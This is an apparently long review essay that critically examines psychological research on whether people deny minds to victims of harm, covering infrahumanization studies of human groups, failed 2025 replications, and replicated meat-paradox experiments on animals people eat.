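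The participants in this example would still have engaged in mind denial, since they would have rated the victims as feeling less of everything. This is arguably a more drastic form of mind denial than infrahumanization, because a being that feels little fear or sadness has less to lose from being attacked than one that merely lacks nostalgia. These researchers were looking for a selective effect, so they weren't prepared to draw much from a general one.

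The samples were also weak. Psychology undergraduates made up the first two samples in 2006 and the first in 2009, and all three were relatively small. The other 2009 experiment used teenagers from one secondary school. Narrow samples are a particular problem for a claim about nations, since students may know little of the history or may have just covered it in class. Small samples also produce unstable estimates, and those that reach statistical significance tend to exaggerate the real effect. Brennan and colleagues describe the effects in these papers as small and suggest that they may be difficult or impossible to detect in many settings.

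Castano and Giner-Sorolla told Brennan's team that they no longer had the list of emotions from the 2006 experiments, so nobody can now repeat those experiments exactly. The results of the five experiments are all in the same direction, which is some evidence for the effect. But only one of the four interactions that Brennan and colleagues report was clearly significant, which is weak support for a finding that reviewers often cite as established. Zlobina and colleagues, for instance, use the 2006 paper to argue that people need dehumanization to justify violating rights that they recognise.

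### American soldiers and Iraqi prisoners

*Ingroup Glorification, Moral Disengagement, and Justice in the Context of Collective Violence* (Leidner, Castano and colleagues, 2010), which shares two authors with the 2006 paper, reports experiments in which the killers' nationality made no difference to how people saw the victims. In the first, 306 Americans read a newspaper article, based on confirmed abuses by American personnel, about soldiers who tortured Iraqi prisoners to death. The soldiers were American for half the readers and Iraqi for the rest. A second experiment, with 148 Americans, used Australian soldiers instead of Iraqi ones.

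Participants rated statements about Iraqis, such as whether they were less civilized than other populations and whether parts of Iraqi life were "typical of a backward culture". They also rated how strongly the dead prisoners' families had felt 13 painful emotions, including sorrow, fear, shame and humiliation, when they heard the news. Participants did not rate Iraqis more negatively or the families' emotions as weaker when the killers were American. In the first experiment, they rated the families' emotions as strong, averaging about 4 on a 5-point scale.

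American participants wanted less justice when the soldiers were American than when they were Iraqi, although they did not think any less of the people the American soldiers had killed. In the first experiment, their support for punishing the soldiers and compensating the families averaged 4.76 out of 7 when the soldiers were American and 5.70 when they were Iraqi. In the second, the averages were 6.63 and 7.51 out of 9.

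Leidner and colleagues had expected this. In their view, people dehumanize victims to some extent whoever commits an atrocity, but this works as an excuse only when their own side is to blame. Their evidence comes from participants who glorify their country, meaning they think it is superior to others and see criticism of it as disloyal. These participants dehumanized Iraqis more in both conditions, but demanded less justice than other participants only when the soldiers were American. In that condition, their greater dehumanization of Iraqis and their lower estimates of the families' suffering statistically accounted for the gap.

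If this is right, people already hold the low opinion of the victims and use it when their own side has done harm. This differs from the 2006 paper's claim that learning of the harm *produces* more infrahumanization. It also fits awkwardly with the modern claim set out earlier, since people's view of the victim would not have changed. Dehumanization could still serve as a justification, but researchers would have to look for it in how people use their opinions, and the evidence for that in these experiments is correlational.

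Several features of the study weaken this as a refutation. When the torturers in the article were Iraqi, readers who called Iraqis uncivilized may have been thinking of the torturers, which would raise scores in the comparison condition. Leidner and colleagues noticed that the torturers and victims shared a nationality and switched to Australian torturers, but Australia was an American ally in Iraq, so American readers could have felt some responsibility for what its soldiers did. The statements about Iraqi culture are also blunt, since someone can call a culture backward without doubting that its members feel remorse or hope. The ratings of the families' emotions measure mind denial more directly, but few people would deny that parents grieve for a son who died under torture.

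### Whether it makes anyone feel less guilty

Castano and Giner-Sorolla found that guilt and infrahumanization both rose but were uncorrelated. Two opposite effects could have cancelled out. Guilt may have led people to infrahumanize the victims, and infrahumanizing them may then have relieved the guilt.

*Dehumanization and guilt as distinct but related predictors of support for reparation policies* (Zebel, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2008) reports two studies that varied whether participants' own group appeared to have behaved well or badly in the past. In both, participants supported reparations more if they felt more guilt and less if they dehumanized the other group more. The first study measured dehumanization along with guilt and found the two unrelated, as in 2006. The second measured dehumanization before participants read anything about their group's behaviour. In that study, participants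 who dehumanized the other group more felt less guilt, which partly explained their lower support for reparations.

This is roughly what one would expect if the two effects cancel out. People who have not yet read about the wrongdoing can't be dehumanizing the victims to escape the guilt of reading about it, so measuring dehumanization beforehand should show only the relieving effect. Measuring it afterwards mixes the two effects. However, two studies can differ for many reasons, and people who dehumanize a group probably also dislike it, which could by itself make them feel less guilty.

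The second study also reverses the order of events in the claim about harm already done. It suggests that people who already see a group as less human feel less guilt when they learn what happened to it. This supports the claim's premise that dehumanization can ease guilt, but doesn't show whether guilt leads people to dehumanize.

Guilt is worth measuring because it seems to affect what people are willing to do. In *Nuestra culpa*, Brown, Gonzalez and colleagues (2008) followed non-Indigenous Chileans in two studies, one lasting eight weeks and the other six months. Those who felt more collective guilt about the treatment of the Mapuche, Chile's largest Indigenous group, later had more favourable attitudes to reparation. Shame did not directly predict later attitudes. If dehumanizing the victims does reduce guilt, it could therefore make them less likely to be compensated.

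In their 2006 paper, Castano and Giner-Sorolla thought that people might infrahumanize victims and offer them reparations at the same time. Equity theorists, by contrast, treated repaying a victim and thinking less of her as alternatives. The results of Zebel and colleagues are closer to equity theory, because those who dehumanized more wanted to pay less. But the same link appears among people who did not cause the harm. Amy Cuddy and colleagues found in 2007 that people who attributed fewer uniquely human emotions to Hurricane Katrina survivors of another race were less willing to help them.

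A low view of someone's mind can reduce the compensation he receives for a wrong, as in a Hungarian court case that Leidner and colleagues recount. In 2003 two Roma men sued after the authorities had wrongly accused them of murder. The judge awarded them less than they had asked for, on the grounds that they had "more primitive personalities than the average" and so had suffered less psychological damage. He acknowledged the wrong but denied that it had hurt them very much. He may not have formed this opinion because the state had wronged the men, since prejudice against Roma was common enough in Hungary for him to have held it long before they came to court.

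## The 2025 studies that did not find the effect

Brennan and colleagues tested whether people also infrahumanize the victims of harms that Britain contributes to today. They preregistered and ran three studies, each with 252 UK adults. Because earlier research had linked infrahumanization to conservative views, they recruited almost equal numbers from the political left and right. Participants who read that UK residents were responsible for the harm did not attribute fewer uniquely human emotions to the victims than those who read that companies were responsible.

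### Climate change in Lagos and cheap clothes

The first study was about Lagos, in Nigeria. Two-thirds of the participants read the same four paragraphs on how climate change harms the city's residents. Half of them then read about UK residents' contribution to climate change, and the other half read about the contribution of multinational oil companies. The remaining third read about life in Lagos, with no mention of climate change. All the participants then used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how much residents of Lagos typically feel each of 16 emotions, the same ones that Čehajić and colleagues had used in 2009. The averages were as follows:

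| | UK residents responsible | Oil companies responsible | No harm mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from climate change | 89.4 | 86.3 | 71.4 |
| Responsibility of UK citizens | 63.2 | 44.2 | 41.4 |
| Pleasant, uniquely human emotions | 53.9 | 50.7 | 64.8 |
| Unpleasant, uniquely human emotions | 43.6 | 44.8 | 34.1 |
| Pleasant, shared emotions | 52.4 | 48.9 | 64.3 |
| Unpleasant, shared emotions | 67.7 | 67.7 | 43.1 |

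Participants who read about Britain's contribution held UK citizens 19 points more responsible than those who read about oil companies did, and the two groups thought the harm was about equally bad. If people infrahumanize those their own side has harmed, the first group should have given lower ratings for uniquely human emotions. Their ratings were about 3 points higher for the pleasant emotions and 1 point lower for the unpleasant ones, but neither difference was significant.

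Infrahumanization also requires ratings to drop more for uniquely human emotions than for shared ones. Averaged over pleasant and unpleasant emotions, ratings of uniquely human emotions were 1.0 point higher when UK residents were responsible, and ratings of shared emotions were 1.75 points higher. The selective effect was therefore only 0.75 points on a 100-point scale.

The second study was about textile workers who make fast fashion. Participants read about the exploitation of these workers, and then about either British shoppers' demand for the clothes or company bosses who put profit before safe working conditions. Reading about shoppers' demand made participants hold the UK more responsible (69.1 against 55.9), but it did not lower their ratings of the workers' uniquely human emotions. Ratings of both pleasant emotions (32.6 against 28.9) and unpleasant ones (50.2 against 49.4) were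 slightly higher in this group.

### What people expected the victims to feel

Participants in both studies expected harmed people to feel worse, whoever had harmed them. When they read about climate change, they thought residents of Lagos felt pleasant emotions less and unpleasant ones more, and it made little difference whether they read that Britain or oil companies were to blame. Brennan and colleagues suggest that some participants may have exaggerated the victims' distress to make moral amends or to show empathy. A simpler explanation is that participants inferred the distress from the four paragraphs they had just read about the victims' suffering.

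Brennan and colleagues describe this pattern as the same for uniquely human and shared emotions, but the two differ in the size of the effect, though not its direction. In the Lagos study, harm raised ratings of sadness, disgust, anger and fear by about 25 points, but ratings of remorse, guilt, shame and resentment by only about 10. That makes sense, because people whose city is in danger have much more reason to be afraid than to feel guilty.

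When the text mentioned no harm, ratings of shared emotions were on average about 4 points higher than ratings of uniquely human ones. The gap was about 11 points both when UK residents were responsible for harm and when a third party, oil companies, was responsible, so the increase came from reading about harm. A researcher who had no third-party condition could easily have mistaken it for infrahumanization in response to guilt.

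### Sixty-four emotions instead of sixteen

Sixteen emotions may be too few to pick up a subtle effect, so the third study, which was again about Lagos, used 64. Following Castano and Giner-Sorolla, it treated humanness as a matter of degree. Participants first rated how uniquely human and how pleasant each emotion was. They then spent a minute listing uses for a brick, to take their minds off those ratings. Finally, they read about Lagos and rated how typical each emotion was of its residents.

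The prediction was that the slope relating typicality to humanness would be more negative when UK residents were responsible. It was −.128 in that condition, −.202 when oil companies were responsible and −.150 when the text mentioned no harm. On the 0 to 100 scales used for all ratings, an emotion rated 50 points more uniquely human was rated about 6 points less typical when UK residents were responsible, and about 10 points less typical when oil companies were. The difference was in the opposite direction to the prediction and far from significant (p = .68).

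Pleasantness made a much bigger difference. When the text mentioned no harm, participants thought that the more pleasant an emotion was, the more residents of Lagos felt it (a slope of .329). In both harm conditions the relationship reversed (slopes of −.198 when UK residents were responsible and −.314 when oil companies were). Both slopes differed significantly from the slope in the no-harm condition but not from each other. Brennan and colleagues had predicted this from their first two studies.

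### What the studies could have missed

All three studies are conceptual replications, so they can't show that the original results were wrong. No one can directly replicate the 2006 experiments because the list of emotions is lost. Someone could still repeat the 2009 experiments with Serbian and Chilean participants, which would be a fairer test of those findings.

The harm was also very different. Few people in Britain think they are killing anyone when they heat their homes or buy a T-shirt, and each person's share of the damage is tiny. Brennan and colleagues argue that these harms may feel more real to participants than colonial history does, because many participants contribute to them all the time. But someone who feels bad about buying cheap clothes can buy fewer. If equity theorists are right that people think less of victims mainly when they can't repay them, infrahumanization should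 be strongest after a massacre, which nobody can undo.

The studies did not measure guilt or discomfort, so it isn't clear how bad the participants felt. Participants rated how responsible UK citizens were, which a person can do without feeling any guilt. Those who read about oil companies or company bosses still held the UK partly responsible, with average ratings between 44 and 56. The studies therefore compared more responsibility with less, and an effect that needs only a little guilt might have appeared in both conditions.

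The first two studies had a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but the original effects were small. In the Lagos study, the 95% confidence interval for pleasant, uniquely human emotions ran from about 2 points lower to 9 points higher when UK residents were responsible. For unpleasant ones, it ran from 7 points lower to 4 points higher. These intervals rule out a large drop in the pleasant emotions but not a modest drop in the unpleasant ones.

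Brennan and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. In each of the first two studies, the hypothesis that responsibility made no difference predicted the ratings of unpleasant, uniquely human emotions more than five times as well as the hypothesis that it did. For the pleasant emotions the figure was about 2.5, which is weak support for no difference. However, these emotions got slightly *higher* ratings when the UK was responsible, so the weaker result doesn't favour infrahumanization.

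Although the third study used 64 emotions, it could detect only big differences between the slopes. The researchers compared the slopes with a test designed for correlations, and reported that ordinary correlations gave the same result. With about 60 emotions in each analysis and a slope of −.202 when oil companies were responsible, the slope when the UK was responsible would have had to be about −.51 for the difference to be significant. The test also treated the two sets of ratings as independent, although they covered nearly the same emotions. A test that matched them emotion by emotion would probably have been more sensitive. The study is useful mainly because its result was not even in the predicted direction.

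Together, the studies are good evidence against the idea that people generally infrahumanize anyone their group has harmed. They are weaker evidence about massacres, but the earlier evidence for the effect in those cases was also weak. Brennan and colleagues conclude that infrahumanization after harm is less common than researchers often assume. They don't deny that people dehumanize victims in other ways, such as openly calling them less than human. Researchers did replicate the comparable finding about animals that people eat.

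### Uniquely human, or just nicer

Even if Brennan and colleagues had found lower ratings for uniquely human emotions, the ratings would have been hard to interpret. Researchers have long tried to balance pleasant and unpleasant emotions in their lists, but how an emotion feels is different from what it suggests about the person feeling it. Guilt is unpleasant, yet people think better of a wrongdoer who feels it than of one who doesn't, while schadenfreude is pleasant but reflects badly on the person. Researchers call emotions prosocial if people associate them with kindness and antisocial if people associate them with unkindness.

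On the 2009 list, remorse is a uniquely human emotion and anger is a shared one. A Serbian participant who thought Bosnian Muslims were callous would probably rate them low on remorse and high on anger. That would count as infrahumanization, even though he was only calling them bad people.

Enock, Flavell, Tipper and colleagues (2021), in *No convincing evidence outgroups are denied uniquely human characteristics*, raised the same problem for character traits. Earlier researchers had mostly asked about desirable human traits, such as warmth, civility and rationality, but people readily attribute undesirable human traits, such as arrogance and jealousy, to groups they dislike. When Enock and colleagues balanced the two kinds of trait in seven experiments, participants attributed the desirable ones more to their own group and the undesirable ones more to the other group, but did not deny the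 other group human traits as such.

The problem also affects research on how people treat others. In *Reduced helping intentions are better explained by the attribution of antisocial emotions*, Enock and Over (2022) first used emotions from earlier studies and replicated their finding that people were less willing to help those to whom they attributed fewer uniquely human emotions. The link disappeared when Enock and Over chose emotions that were equally prosocial.

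In *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?*, Bunce, Eggleston and colleagues (2025) collected the emotion words from 152 studies in 84 papers to find out how common the problem is. They had 600 people rate 250 emotions. A third rated how uniquely human each emotion was, a third how pleasant it was, and a third how kind someone who regularly feels it is likely to be. In nearly every study, the emotions chosen as uniquely human were indeed rated as more human. But in 121 of the 152 studies (79.6%), including 21 of the 22 in the ten most cited papers, at least some of the uniquely human emotions were also more prosocial than the shared ones they were compared with. Another 25 studies had a mismatch in the opposite direction, and only six had none.

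The mismatch seems to come from the words researchers pick. Across all 250 emotions, the more uniquely human ones were very slightly less prosocial. Nostalgia, modesty and wickedness were among the ten most uniquely human terms, and wickedness was also among the ten least prosocial.

Bunce and colleagues then showed how much the choice of words can matter. They asked 140 right-wing British Christians how strongly Christians and Muslims typically feel various emotions. The participants rated two lists from published studies, one with the worst mismatch in prosociality and one with the best match:

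| | Christians | Muslims |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-matched list, uniquely human emotions | 70.2 | 60.6 |
| Worst-matched list, shared emotions | 63.9 | 63.2 |
| Best-matched list, uniquely human emotions | 66.7 | 62.1 |
| Best-matched list, shared emotions | 65.7 | 61.4 |

The worst-matched list produced the classic infrahumanization pattern. With the best-matched list, the same people attributed more emotions of both kinds to Christians, by about the same amount. This second result is mind denial at most, not infrahumanization. The experiment covers only one pair of groups and the two most extreme lists, so it doesn't show that most published effects would disappear. Bunce and colleagues say they haven't falsified the theory. Their raters were English speakers, while many of the original studies used other languages, in which the words may have different overtones.

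Brennan and colleagues used the 2009 list, one of the mismatched ones, in their first two studies. In one way, this strengthens their result. If participants had come to dislike the victims because Britain had harmed them, they should have given the victims lower ratings on the kinder emotions, and the list would have made this look like infrahumanization. Ratings did not fall, so there was no sign of dislike either. But participants who felt responsible may have felt sorry for the victims and thought better of them, which would raise ratings of the kinder emotions and could hide real infrahumanization.

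Bunce and colleagues exempt the few studies that treat humanness as a matter of degree, including the 2006 paper by Castano and Giner-Sorolla. Such a study can still mislead if the more uniquely human emotions on its list are also kinder, and nobody can check this for the 2006 paper because its list is lost.

### Replies from infrahumanization researchers

Most of the replies answer an earlier critique by Harriet Over, who also co-wrote all four of the critical papers described here. Similar results from a team with no stake in the argument would help. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, wrote that Over was attacking "an unrecognizable straw man". They held that dehumanizing people means seeing them as less human, so a dehumanized group can still be credited with some human qualities. They also argued that a word like "spiteful"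 mostly expresses disapproval, and is a suitable measure only if people consider spite especially human. That condition is reasonable, and the later ratings of wickedness suggest that some nasty terms meet it.

The strongest reply is an experimental paper, *Dehumanization after all* (Vaes, 2023). In two preregistered studies with about 125 people each, British participants rated the 60 traits that Enock's team had used. They rated how typical each trait was of UK nationals and of immigrants, how positive it was and how human it was. For each participant, Vaes then calculated the correlation between how typical and how human the traits were, controlling for how positive they were. This avoids relying on other people's opinions about which traits are human.

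Participants associated UK nationals with more human traits than immigrants in both studies. The difference was 0.68 standard deviations when "human" meant unlike other species, and 0.28 when it meant unlike robots. Dislike can't easily explain this, because participants, most of whom were probably left-wing, described immigrants more positively than UK nationals. But the underlying correlations were tiny, averaging between −.07 and .08.

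The effect was also larger for negative traits. Vaes suggests that people find their own group's flaws easier to bear if those flaws make them "only human". If so, part of the effect is people making excuses for themselves, which needn't involve any change in how they see immigrants. The studies are decent evidence that people can see a group they like as less human, but they were not about harm, so they don't show that harming a group makes people see it that way.

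In *A Process Account of Dehumanization*, Vaes, Dapor and colleagues (2026) accepted part of the criticism. They agreed that Over had exposed "an important weakness" in measures based on traits and emotions, because a researcher can never be sure that testing a different human attribute wouldn't have reversed the result. They still think that dehumanization differs from dislike. One of their arguments comes from a study of children aged three to six, who disliked an outgroup well before they could understand that other people can have false beliefs. Only children who had begun to understand this also rated the outgroup as less human. If dehumanization were just dislike, the two should have appeared together.

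Vaes and his co-authors now prefer measures that don't use words. In four of their experiments, participants saw a series of human faces with an occasional doll-like face. An unexpected picture normally produces a particular electrical response in the brain, which is larger the more the picture stands out. In almost all the experiments, the doll-like faces produced a smaller response when they appeared among outgroup faces than among faces from the participants' own group. The researchers take this to mean that participants processed outgroup faces a little more like objects, but participants may instead have paid less attention to them. Either way, the method could be useful for testing the claim about harm, since participants can't easily adjust a brain response to look sympathetic. So far, the experiments have compared people's own group with other groups, but have not compared groups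 harmed by the participants' own side with groups harmed by someone else.

Infrahumanization researchers do not seem to have published a direct reply to either of the 2025 papers, and the 2026 review cites neither. They are still working out how their own measures relate. In April 2026 the European Association of Social Psychology circulated *Call for unpublished data*, a request from researchers who want to show that subtle measures of dehumanization, such as emotion ratings, don't always agree with blatant ones. These researchers expect the measures to agree when people feel that harsher views are justified, for example because the other group seems threatening. If they are right, people who attribute plenty of hope and remorse to a group might still place it low on the Ascent scale, and Brennan and colleagues would have missed this.

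## Denying minds to animals that are eaten

Most people like animals and don't want them to suffer, yet most eat them. Psychologists call this conflict the meat paradox. *Resolving the meat-paradox* (Bastian and Loughnan, 2017) reports that about 97% of Americans eat meat, and that many meat eaters feel uncomfortable when something links their food to an animal's death. They could stop eating meat, but few do. Instead they can tell themselves that eating meat is natural, normal or necessary, or decide that cows don't feel very much.

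Meat eating is a convenient case for studying mind denial because experimenters can serve participants beef. It is also an instrumental harm, one that people do as a means to something else and not because they think the victim deserves it. Nobody thinks a cow is to blame for being eaten, so if people lower their opinion of her mind, this is probably not a disguised form of blame.

### Beef or nuts

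Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, gave participants either dried beef or nuts to eat, then asked them how much moral concern they felt obliged to show animals and had them judge a cow's moral status and mental states. Eating beef directly lowered the obligation they felt to show concern for animals in general and the moral status they gave the cow. It only indirectly lowered their ratings of the mental states that a cow needs in order to suffer.

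An indirect effect means that eating beef changed one rating, presumably of moral concern for cows, and that people who gave a lower rating there also tended to give the cow's mind a lower rating. Because the experimenters decided who ate what, the change in moral concern can be attributed to the beef. The link between moral concern and the ratings of the cow's mind is only a correlation, and people who care little about cows may always have thought that cows feel little. The experiment is therefore better evidence that eating beef makes people care less about cows than that it makes them deny cows a mind.

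### A lamb in a field and a lamb bound for the abattoir

*Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012) reports three studies of Australian students. In the first, students rated 32 animals, from gorillas to houseflies, on ten mental capacities such as pain, fear, memory and planning. They also rated how willing they would be to eat each animal, how bad they would feel if they did, and how wrong it would be. The more mind an animal seemed to have, the less willing students were to eat it (r = −.42), the worse they expected to feel (r = .77) and the more wrong they thought it would be (r = .80).

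These correlations could arise because eating animals leads people to attribute less mind to them, or because people avoid eating animals they consider clever. The correlations also depend on which animals a study includes. In 2019, Possidónio and colleagues found no link between edibility and perceived mind, using a list made up largely of mammals and birds.

In the second study, an experiment, 66 meat eaters saw a picture of a cow or a sheep on grass and read that it would move to other paddocks and spend most of its time grazing with others. They rated the animal on 15 mental capacities from 1 to 7. After five minutes on an unrelated task, they saw the other species, also on grass, read that it would go to an abattoir and end up as supermarket meat, and rated it too. The average rating was 4.30 for the grazing animal and 4.08 for the animal bound for slaughter.

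Participants rated two different animals, always the grazing one first, rather than rating one animal before and after learning its fate. They might have given lower ratings the second time simply because they were bored. Bastian and colleagues partly address this in a footnote, which reports that 57 vegetarians did the same task and gave almost identical ratings to both animals (5.06 and 5.07), although boredom should have affected them too. But the vegetarians were older and took part near a vegetarian restaurant, so the two groups aren't closely comparable.

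In *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated both studies with 959 American meat eaters. The paper was a registered report, so reviewers approved the plan before the team collected any data. In the first study, the correlations were almost the same as before (−.45, .80 and .83). In the second, learning that an animal would become food lowered participants' ratings of its mind by d = 0.30, compared with d = 0.40 originally.

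Each person's drop is their rating of the grazing animal minus their rating of the animal bound for slaughter. A d of 0.30 means that the average drop was 0.30 times the standard deviation of the drops, which measures how much they varied from person to person. If the drops follow a bell curve, about 62% of people rated the animal bound for slaughter lower and about 38% rated it higher. The average rating fell slightly, from 4.81 to 4.66 on a 7-point scale.

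Other researchers divide by the standard deviation of the ratings, which usually gives a smaller number. Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024), in *Meating of the Minds*, appear to have done this in two preregistered studies that tested the same idea with a different procedure. They reported effects of 0.15 and 0.11 and described them as smaller than the original. The table gives both kinds of d, some calculated here from the published figures. It splits Tan and colleagues' second study into two groups because some participants saw a picture of an animal being slaughtered and others only read about it.

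| | People | Grazing animal | Animal bound for slaughter | d from the drops | d from the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastian and colleagues | 66 | 4.30 | 4.08 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 959 | 4.81 | 4.66 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Tan and colleagues, first study | 311 | 4.84 | 4.64 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Tan and colleagues, second study, picture | 117 | 4.94 | 4.76 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Tan and colleagues, second study, text only | 115 | 5.01 | 4.97 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

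The effect in the picture groups is about as large as in the replication, relative to the spread of the ratings. Jacobs and colleagues kept the original order, so their replication couldn't rule out boredom on its own. The first of Tan and colleagues' studies helps address this because half the participants saw the slaughtered animal first, and the order made no difference.

The text-only group is harder to explain. Its materials were the closest to the original, and 115 people should usually be enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the replication. One difference is that Tan and colleagues asked in this study about "cows" or "pigs" in general, not about "this cow". Perhaps people will see less of a mind in one doomed animal without changing their view of the species. The result may also be chance, since the text and picture groups didn't differ significantly from each other.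 Tan and colleagues also mention a 2016 experiment in which Kunst and Hohle found no mind denial.

The tendency to deny minds to animals that are eaten is a small effect, but it has replicated well, and better than infrahumanization of human victims, which Brennan and colleagues did not find in 2025.

### Waiting for the roast

Bastian and colleagues' third study comes closest to testing self-justification, but Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat it. FORRT, which keeps a public record of replications, lists their work as the only replication of the 2012 paper, so the third study's result depends on data from its original 120 students.

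The students first rated a cow or a sheep. About 20 minutes later they joined a supposedly separate study of consumer behaviour. The experimenters told them they might have to eat meat but could do a dull letter-crossing task instead. Eight people declined to eat meat and dropped out. The rest wrote an essay on how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket, with a bowl of apples and a plate of roast meat on the table. Half expected to taste the meat afterwards and half the apples. While the experimenters fetched plates and cutlery, the students rated the animal they had just written about, which was not the one they had rated at the start.

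| | First rating | Rating while waiting to eat |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to eat meat | 4.31 | 4.03 |
| Expected to eat apples | 4.40 | 4.38 |

Only the students who expected to eat meat lowered their ratings. This comparison is better than the one in the second study because both groups had thought about slaughter and had the food in front of them. It also doesn't depend on the free-choice effect that 39 laboratories failed to find, since all the students had agreed to eat meat if asked.

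The apple group's ratings barely moved, which is odd because these students had just written a whole essay on meat production, while in the second study a sentence about an abattoir was enough to lower ratings. Bastian and colleagues suggest that the essay writers could avoid words like "butchered", and that being told they would eat apples eased their discomfort for a while. Both explanations are reasonable, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results.

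### Whether it makes anyone feel better

Bastian and colleagues asked the students about their mood at the end. Those waiting for meat felt slightly more negative than those waiting for apples (2.03 against 1.84), a difference that could easily be chance. Across both groups, students whose ratings of the animals had dropped more reported fewer negative feelings (r = −.19). A test of whether expecting meat affected mood indirectly, through mind denial, was just significant.

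The researchers took this as evidence that denying an animal's mind relieves discomfort. They argued that the two groups should report similar moods because the meat group had by then had the chance to deny the animal's mind. But the moods would also be similar if hardly anyone had been upset to begin with. And the causation behind the correlation could run the other way. A student who found the essay distressing might dwell on what the animal goes through and so credit it with more feeling.

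Tan and colleagues looked for the same link. In their first study it was in the expected direction but not significant (r = .14). In the second they measured mood both before and after the reminder of slaughter, and people who lowered their ratings more also had a more favourable change in mood (r = .20). Measuring mood twice rules out that some participants were just cheerful all along, but it doesn't show that thinking less of the animal made them feel better.

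Outside the laboratory, *How Conflicted Are Farmers About Meat?*, a survey of livestock farmers and other people, also found that those who denied cows' minds more felt less conflict about meat. Farmers felt the least conflict. They did not credit cows with more mental capacities than non-farmers did, which is a little surprising for people who spend their days with livestock. They may be protecting themselves, or they may have a realistic view of cows that others share.

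All of this evidence is correlational, and the correlations are weak. An r of .20 means that differences in mind denial account for about 4% of the differences in mood. A better test would randomly assign half the participants to rate the animal before reporting their mood and the other half to report their mood first. If mind denial brings relief, those who rated the animal first should report feeling better. Even this test could miss the effect, because people might deny the animal's mind without being asked to rate it.

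### Whether the label "food" is enough

People may also see less mind in a cow because they think of it as food, even if they feel no guilt about eating it. Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011), in *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing of animals*, proposed that calling an animal food draws attention to qualities such as tenderness and flavour, and that people overlook its capacity to suffer because it is irrelevant to cooking.

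To test this, they had 80 Americans read about Bennett's tree kangaroo. The text described it as unique to Papua New Guinea, although it actually lives in Australia. None of the participants had ever been to Papua New Guinea, and presumably none had eaten a tree kangaroo. They read one of four versions:

- the animal simply lives in Papua New Guinea;
- it often dies when storms knock it out of trees;
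- local people collect the ones that storms have killed, and eat them;
- local people hunt it and eat it.

Participants who had read that people eat the tree kangaroo thought it would suffer less if harmed. Whether people hunted the animal or found it dead made no difference, and death in a storm did not lower the ratings by itself. So participants, who had nothing to do with the animal's death, denied it some capacity to suffer even when no human had killed it.

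This is a real problem for the self-justification account, although the experiment had only about 20 people in each group. Thinking of the animal as food is a simple explanation for the 2010 result, since someone chewing dried beef has good reason to think of cows that way, and for the abattoir experiments, where the text calls the animal a meat product. But the experiment doesn't entirely rule out motivation. Most Americans eat meat, and a person who eats beef every week has an interest in believing that animals people eat don't suffer much, including those on the other side of the world.

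The roast-meat experiment is the best evidence that labelling an animal as food doesn't fully explain why people deny it a mind. Both groups wrote about turning an animal into food, but only the group about to eat meat lowered their ratings of the animal's mind. The label could still explain the difference if people expecting roast lamb think harder about its flavour than people expecting an apple. Testing that would require a group who expect to watch someone else eat the lamb.

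Personality might also help decide between the explanations. If people deny animals' minds because they feel torn about eating meat, those who care most about animals should do it most. But Tan and colleagues found that neither compassion nor agreeableness predicted stronger mind denial in either study, and neither did solidarity with animals, which they measured only in the first. They suggest that people who care about animals might stay conflicted or give up meat instead. People more committed to eating meat denied animals' minds more in the second study, as the dissonance account predicts, but not in the first.

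Both processes are probably at work. Bratanova and colleagues think so too, and point out that in everyday life people usually categorize an animal as food and want to eat it at the same time.

### Before the meal or after it

Only the 2010 experiment asked people about an animal after they had eaten meat, and its effect on how much mind they attributed to the animal was indirect. In the abattoir experiments, the animal is going to die. In the roast-meat experiment, people gave their ratings while waiting to eat, and Tan and colleagues had participants choose a meat dish to cook in the following week. The clearest evidence of mind denial therefore comes from people anticipating harm, which fits the rival claim that a low view of the victim gives people permission to harm it.

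The theory that Bastian and colleagues use also concerns future actions. They rely on a version of dissonance theory in which conflicting thoughts are unpleasant because they interfere with action, so people resolve the conflict to go ahead with what they have decided to do. They contrast this with after-the-fact justifications for deeds that society condemns.

Nearly all the participants had already eaten meat many times, so it is hard to tell whether they were justifying past meals or the one to come. A student who attributes less of a mind to a cow while waiting for roast beef may be preparing for this meal or excusing thousands of earlier ones. Researchers could separate the two by studying people who have just given up meat for good, since they have the same past as other meat eaters but don't plan to eat meat again. If people deny animals minds mainly to excuse past meals, these former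 meat eaters should still do it.

The discomfort may come from mixed feelings about meat rather than from anything a person has done. *Disentangling the meat paradox*, a review that appeared after the replication, separates dissonance from ambivalence, which is evaluating something positively and negatively at once. Someone can love the taste of lamb and hate the thought of slaughter while still deciding what to order. The studies of mind denial measured bad feelings in general, so their results don't show whether participants felt dissonance or ambivalence.

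### From cows to people

Bastian and Loughnan think their account helps explain how people dehumanize each other. The meat studies show that people's ratings of another creature's mind can shift within minutes, depending on what they have read or expect to eat. But there are several reasons to expect different results when the victim is human.

People are unsure how much of a mind cows have. The average ratings in these studies are mostly between 4 and 5 on a scale from "definitely does not possess" to "definitely does possess", so a participant can change a rating a little without believing anything absurd. It is much harder to doubt that a person feels pain, especially one who can say so. People who have hurt another person can also say that the victim deserved it, an excuse that meat eaters lack. If blaming the victim is enough to justify the harm, they have less need to deny the victim's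 mind.

The studies of animals and of human groups also measure different things. The meat studies average ratings of many capacities, including planning, wishing, pain and fear, into one score. *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, a study of how people perceive things they eat, cites earlier work in which distress at having to harm a character was tied more closely to the character's capacity for experience than to its agency. If meat eaters mostly gave cows lower ratings for planning, that would do little to ease their guilt about pain, and the averages don't show whether they did. Studies of human groups have mostly measured secondary emotions such as hope and remorse, so the replicated result for animals doesn't contradict the missing result for people.

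The comparison with eating meat seems most useful for harm that is ordinary, profitable and still going on. Buying cheap clothes made by exploited workers fits all three, but British shoppers in the 2025 studies did not deny the workers complex emotions. That is a reason for caution about the comparison, though those shoppers didn't rate the workers' capacity for pain and weren't asked to put on a new shirt before answering.

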